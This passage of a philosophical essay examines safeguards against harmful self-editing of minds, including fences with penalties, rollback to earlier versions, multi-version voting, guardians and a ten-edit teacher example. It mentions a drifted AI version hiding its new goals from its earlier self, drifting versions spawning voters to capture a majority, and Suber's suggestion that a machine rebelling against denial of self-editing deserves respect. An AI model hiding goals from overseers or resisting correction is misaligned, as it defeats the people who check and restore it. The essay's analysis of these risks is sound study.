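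A defender could reply that Link's happiness might still drop, say from 9 to 3 on a scale where 0 is neutral, and that the drop could prompt him to arrange his sister's funeral and comfort her children. This is a good answer to the worry that he would stop responding to events, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a brother ought to grieve and that merely feeling less wonderful is a failure of love. The author treats how good an experience feels as real value, and by that standard Link has lost nothing. Other people may want their happiness to depend on how their friends are doing, which gives them a reason to refuse the design even if it is perfectly safe. Suber would presumably let each of them choose.

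### Safeguards

Since none of these judges can settle every case, a safeguard is most useful if it keeps a later choice open. Suber observes that a machine could instantly ruin itself with one misplaced semicolon and be unable to repair the damage. He also expects precise tools for editing minds to arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them. Even people who dislike interference usually accept it when someone unknowingly risks severe and permanent harm. Suber uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe.

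#### A fence backed by a penalty

Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his oath, *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that he give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The limit should also be conspicuous. Someone who has decided to stop playing a computer game at midnight can tell himself then that the alternative is playing all night, because no later time stands out as a place to stop. This argument would be less convincing if he had chosen 12:10 as his limit.

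The penalty has to exceed the total payment for all the further pills Gandhi would take, not just the sixth. 95%-Gandhi is willing to take five more pills, which pay $1 million each, so if his possessions were worth $3 million to him, he would still come out $2 million ahead by breaking the oath. After that, his friend would have nothing left to destroy. The real Gandhi owned almost nothing, but to deter a Gandhi who was prepared to take all 95 remaining pills, the possessions would have to be worth more than $95 million to him.

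The penalty must also threaten something the later self still values. The man with the button, for example, wouldn't leave it to save his furniture. The fence also deters Gandhi from a sixth edit that would have been good for him, because his friend has no instructions to check what the pill does. And 95%-Gandhi would like to build a fence at 90%, while the method favors the older fence only because it was there first.

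#### An earlier version that can restore itself

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests that an upload or AI system could keep a copy of its earlier self, which would examine each new version and undo changes it judged to be bad. The commenter adds that rollback works much better if the new version stays honest with the old one. But a version that had come to like its new goals would have a strong motive to hide them.

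Suber approves of restoring a machine to an earlier version if it agreed to this beforehand, in a kind of living will that clearly defined a botched edit. Without such an agreement, he compares restoring a competent machine to "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the grounds that the old Methodist would never have converted. He also thinks restoring a machine may be a kind of killing. If Hal 1.0 creates Hal 1.1 and then erases it, a person may have died, and Hal 1.1 might have wanted to erase Hal 1.0 for the same reason.

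Suber suggests giving an edit a time limit, so that it wears off by itself. Some computers do this with a new screen resolution, which reverts after a few seconds unless the user confirms it. That version would be useless to the doctor, because once she had the new feelings, she would confirm them. It would be better for the edit to end whether she liked it or not. She could then decide whether to repeat it, with her old standard back and a memory of what the change was like.

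The memory could still sway her. The German patient who felt perfectly happy at 4 volts was back at 3 the next day, but he asked for a higher setting. A time limit also can't undo what the edited self did to other people. Suber therefore recommends experimenting only when one has no important work to do or is unable to hurt anyone, as Odysseus was when his crew tied him to the mast.

#### Small changes and several judges

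The same commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* advises a mind to replace small parts one by one and never to build a new mind from scratch. Small structural changes take longer but are easier to test and reverse. Small losses can still add up to a total loss, so the commenter also wants several versions of the mind to check the changes. A very old version might advise a more recent one that understands the edit better, or all the versions might vote.

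Having several versions of a mind judge an edit helps more when the versions think differently. If each of three judges misses a harmful edit 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they think exactly alike, all three will miss it 20% of the time. Successive versions of one mind are probably closer to the second case, especially if the changes between them are small.

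A simple majority vote among all versions is also easy to capture. A mind that has begun to drift can make a series of trivial edits, each creating another voter with its new goals, until these voters outnumber the old versions. Giving the oldest version a permanent veto would prevent this. But the commenter thinks some version has to be able to rewrite the whole arrangement, because otherwise it will eventually become a "stupid broken formality", and a version with that power could also remove the veto.

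Goertzel would add a repair process to the checkpoint that approves edits. He calls a goal "possessed" if the rest of the mind would rebuild it after someone deleted it. A person's honesty, for example, could be rebuilt because it is spread through their habits, memories and friendships, but a goal that exists only as a line in a language model's instructions is lost when that line is deleted. The checkpoint would refuse a new edit while the mind is still recovering from the previous one.

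A simple calculation shows why recovery matters. Suppose each round of edits and accidental damage moves a mind 4 points away from its goal, and repair then halves its total distance from that goal. The mind is 2 points away after the first round, 3 after the second and 3.5 after the third, and its distance at the end of a round never reaches 4. If repair instead removed only 3 points each time, the mind would drift 1 point further every round and be 100 points away after 100 rounds, although each round would look much like the one before.

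Goertzel has a mathematical argument for this, which he developed in dialogue with AI systems, but the experiments have not been done yet. He acknowledges that someone could defeat the scheme without changing the goal, by depriving the repair process of computing time. A single approved edit could also be too large to recover from. And regrowth isn't a sign that a goal is good, because a craving for cigarettes can also grow back after someone tries to quit.

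#### A guardian with permission to use force

Yudkowsky's essay *Devil's Offers*, from December 2008 (MinibearRex, 2013, *Seq Rerun Devil's Offers*), discusses a society in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. Adults there can have superintelligent machines edit their minds. The law forbids no peaceful activity, so if someone destroys their own judgment in a rash moment, nobody may cure them against their will. Suber's respect for consent would allow nearly the same, although he would make exceptions for people who had become incompetent.

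In the novel's "Werewolf Contract", the signer appoints a guardian who may use force to keep them away from addictions, bad dreams and other harmful changes to their own mind. Unlike a list of forbidden edits, a guardian can respond to situations the signer never imagined. The signer also needs good sense only on the day they sign, not every day afterward.

If the signer can cancel the contract, they may do so when they most need it, much as the woman with the thalamic electrode asked her family to limit her access to the stimulator and then demanded it back. Thirty days' notice would stop most people who cancel on impulse, but the later doctor would want to cancel just as much on the thirtieth day. If the signer can't cancel, they have given someone permanent power over their mind, and that person may be foolish or corrupt, or may dislike what the signer is becoming.

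If the signer resisted, that wouldn't show which of them was right. Suber suggests that when a machine demands the right to edit itself and rebels against people who deny it that right for its own good, we should recognize it as the kind of person who deserves respect. But a man deprived of his button would also rebel, and so might anyone whose guardian had made a mistake.

#### Limits on who may offer an edit

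The summary that MinibearRex reproduces says it is dangerous to live where a single failure of resolve can lead to permanent addiction. Even someone with only a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in to a standing offer each day has about a 95% chance of giving in at least once in 80 years, and would be almost certain to give in over a thousand years.

Yudkowsky would limit which changes people are offered but leave them free to change themselves. The more dangerous a change is, the more of the work they would have to do themselves. Someone who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure center might have to learn neuroscience, find the right place in the brain and build the equipment. He hopes that by the time people are intelligent enough to do this, they will also be intelligent enough to decide against it. He considers this less intrusive than preventing people from using abilities they developed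 themselves.

The hope is questionable, since technical skill often doesn't come with good judgment. A commenter on the essay points out that knowing how to make a change is easier than knowing how to fix it when it goes wrong. The rule would also deny help to people who need it, such as the woman with the thalamic electrode, who was in severe pain and could hardly have built her own stimulator. The rule would have little effect on an AI system that can already read and rewrite its own code, because the system wouldn't need anyone to make the offer.

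#### Better introspection

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* relies on introspection to keep people's values stable, but an implant that raised someone's intelligence could undermine introspection by doing much of their thinking in a form they couldn't observe. The paper therefore proposes that the implant convert its intermediate results back into ordinary brain activity every few steps, so that the person can keep noticing their own thoughts. This would presumably slow the implant down. The paper also acknowledges that a good design will have to wait until experiments show how small groups of neurons learn.

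Introspection would help most before an edit, when the doctor might see that guilt kept her from turning patients away. Afterward, she could accurately observe that she felt less guilt and be pleased about it. The author suggests choosing people with long records of helping others and having several enhance themselves together, so that companions could notice a change that one person had come to welcome. If they all made the same edits, though, they might all come to welcome the same change.

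### Ten edits and three judges

A hypothetical schoolteacher plans to edit her mind once a year for ten years. She keeps a copy of her original self, which learns nothing of what happens in those years. Her concern for slow learners starts at 100 points. Her original self will accept a total loss of 5 points, but each later self will accept losing another 5 from her current level, as in the Murder-Gandhi story. One rule lets the latest self decide on every edit, a second lets the original decide, and a third requires both to agree.

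| Edit | Effect | Latest self | Original self | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sleep better | Good | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
| 2. Remember names | Good | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
| 3. Concentrate harder | Good, though she starts to overlook upset children | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
| 4. Concentrate harder still | Bad, because she overlooks most of them | Refuses | Accepts | Refuse |
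| 5. Lose 5 points of concern for slow learners | Acceptable, because she worries less at night | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
| 6. Lose 5 more | Bad | Accepts | Refuses | Refuse |
| 7. Lose 5 more | Bad | Accepts | Refuses | Refuse |
| 8. Care about expelled pupils | Good | Accepts | Refuses | Refuse |
| 9. Become more patient | Bad, because a hidden fault makes her enjoy power over children | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |
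| 10. Read faster | Good | Accepts | Accepts | Accept |

The latest self blocks none of the six good or acceptable edits, but she stops only one of the four bad ones. She refuses edit 4 because she has lived with edit 3 and knows what more concentration would do. The original self lacks that experience and approves edit 4. But she stops edits 6 and 7, because she measures the loss from 100 points rather than from the teacher's current level. Requiring both selves to agree stops three of the bad edits. Neither self stops edit 9, because neither knows about the fault, and a third judge who relied on the same description wouldn't stop it either.

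The rule that gives the original self a say blocks edit 8. The original teacher thinks expelled pupils have had their chance. By the eighth year, she has worked in a prison, met some of them and changed her mind. The table lists this edit as good, but that is also a judgment, and the original self would dispute it. Someone who sided with her would say that her rule blocked nothing of value. The other labels are less controversial, but anyone who scores the three rules has to take a side on edits like this one.

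If the original self could hear about the ten years, she might judge the edits better. She could learn about the overlooked children and refuse edit 4, and a description of the prison might persuade her to accept edit 8. But her information would come largely from the teacher, who would have her own reasons for leaving things out.

The rule for undoing an edit should probably be different from the rule for making one. Requiring both selves to agree stopped the most bad edits, but it missed edit 9. Suppose someone later discovers the fault in that edit. The teacher now enjoys having power over children and doesn't want to give it up, so if both selves also had to agree to a repair, she could block it. Letting either self undo an edit alone would solve this, but it would also let the original self undo any change she had come to regret approving, including one that had made the teacher a better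 person.

### Locking in mistakes

The most serious objection to all these safeguards is that, like perfect foresight, they would protect a bad goal as effectively as a good one. A slaveholder with a fence, a saved copy and a loyal guardian could have stayed a slaveholder forever. *The Golden Age* has a character like this, the richest man in history, who has altered his brain so that his values will never change. Suber raises the same concern about people who have changed only themselves. He says that letting an earlier competent decision overrule a later competent one would hold back development.

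A safeguard can delay a change without forbidding it. If caring about expelled pupils is an improvement, the teacher will probably still think so after a year's wait, and she can make the edit then. Losing concern for slow learners is harder to reverse, because afterward there may be nobody who wants it back. This is a good reason for caution, but only if someone can eventually lift the safeguard, since a permanent veto would make blocking an improvement as irreversible as losing a goal. Waiting also prolongs the harm when a mistaken goal hurts other people, as it did for everyone the slaveholder owned.

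It would also help to restrict direct edits but allow ordinary persuasion. The slaveholder could then still read, travel and listen to people who had escaped slavery, and change his mind as others did. This distinction is fairly clear for people but less clear for AI systems, because a developer who wants a model to learn permanently from an argument may have to change its weights, which is also how one would corrupt it.

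Safeguards could also protect abilities instead of goals. Suber finds it easiest to justify interference that restores someone's competence, as when friends sober a man up before his wedding and then let him decide whether to marry. A guardian with only this power could take away the button for a week, feed the man, and ask him whether he wanted it back. This would lock in very little, because the guardian would have no say in his choice. But it would not help the doctor, who was competent throughout her thirty changes and would have said so.
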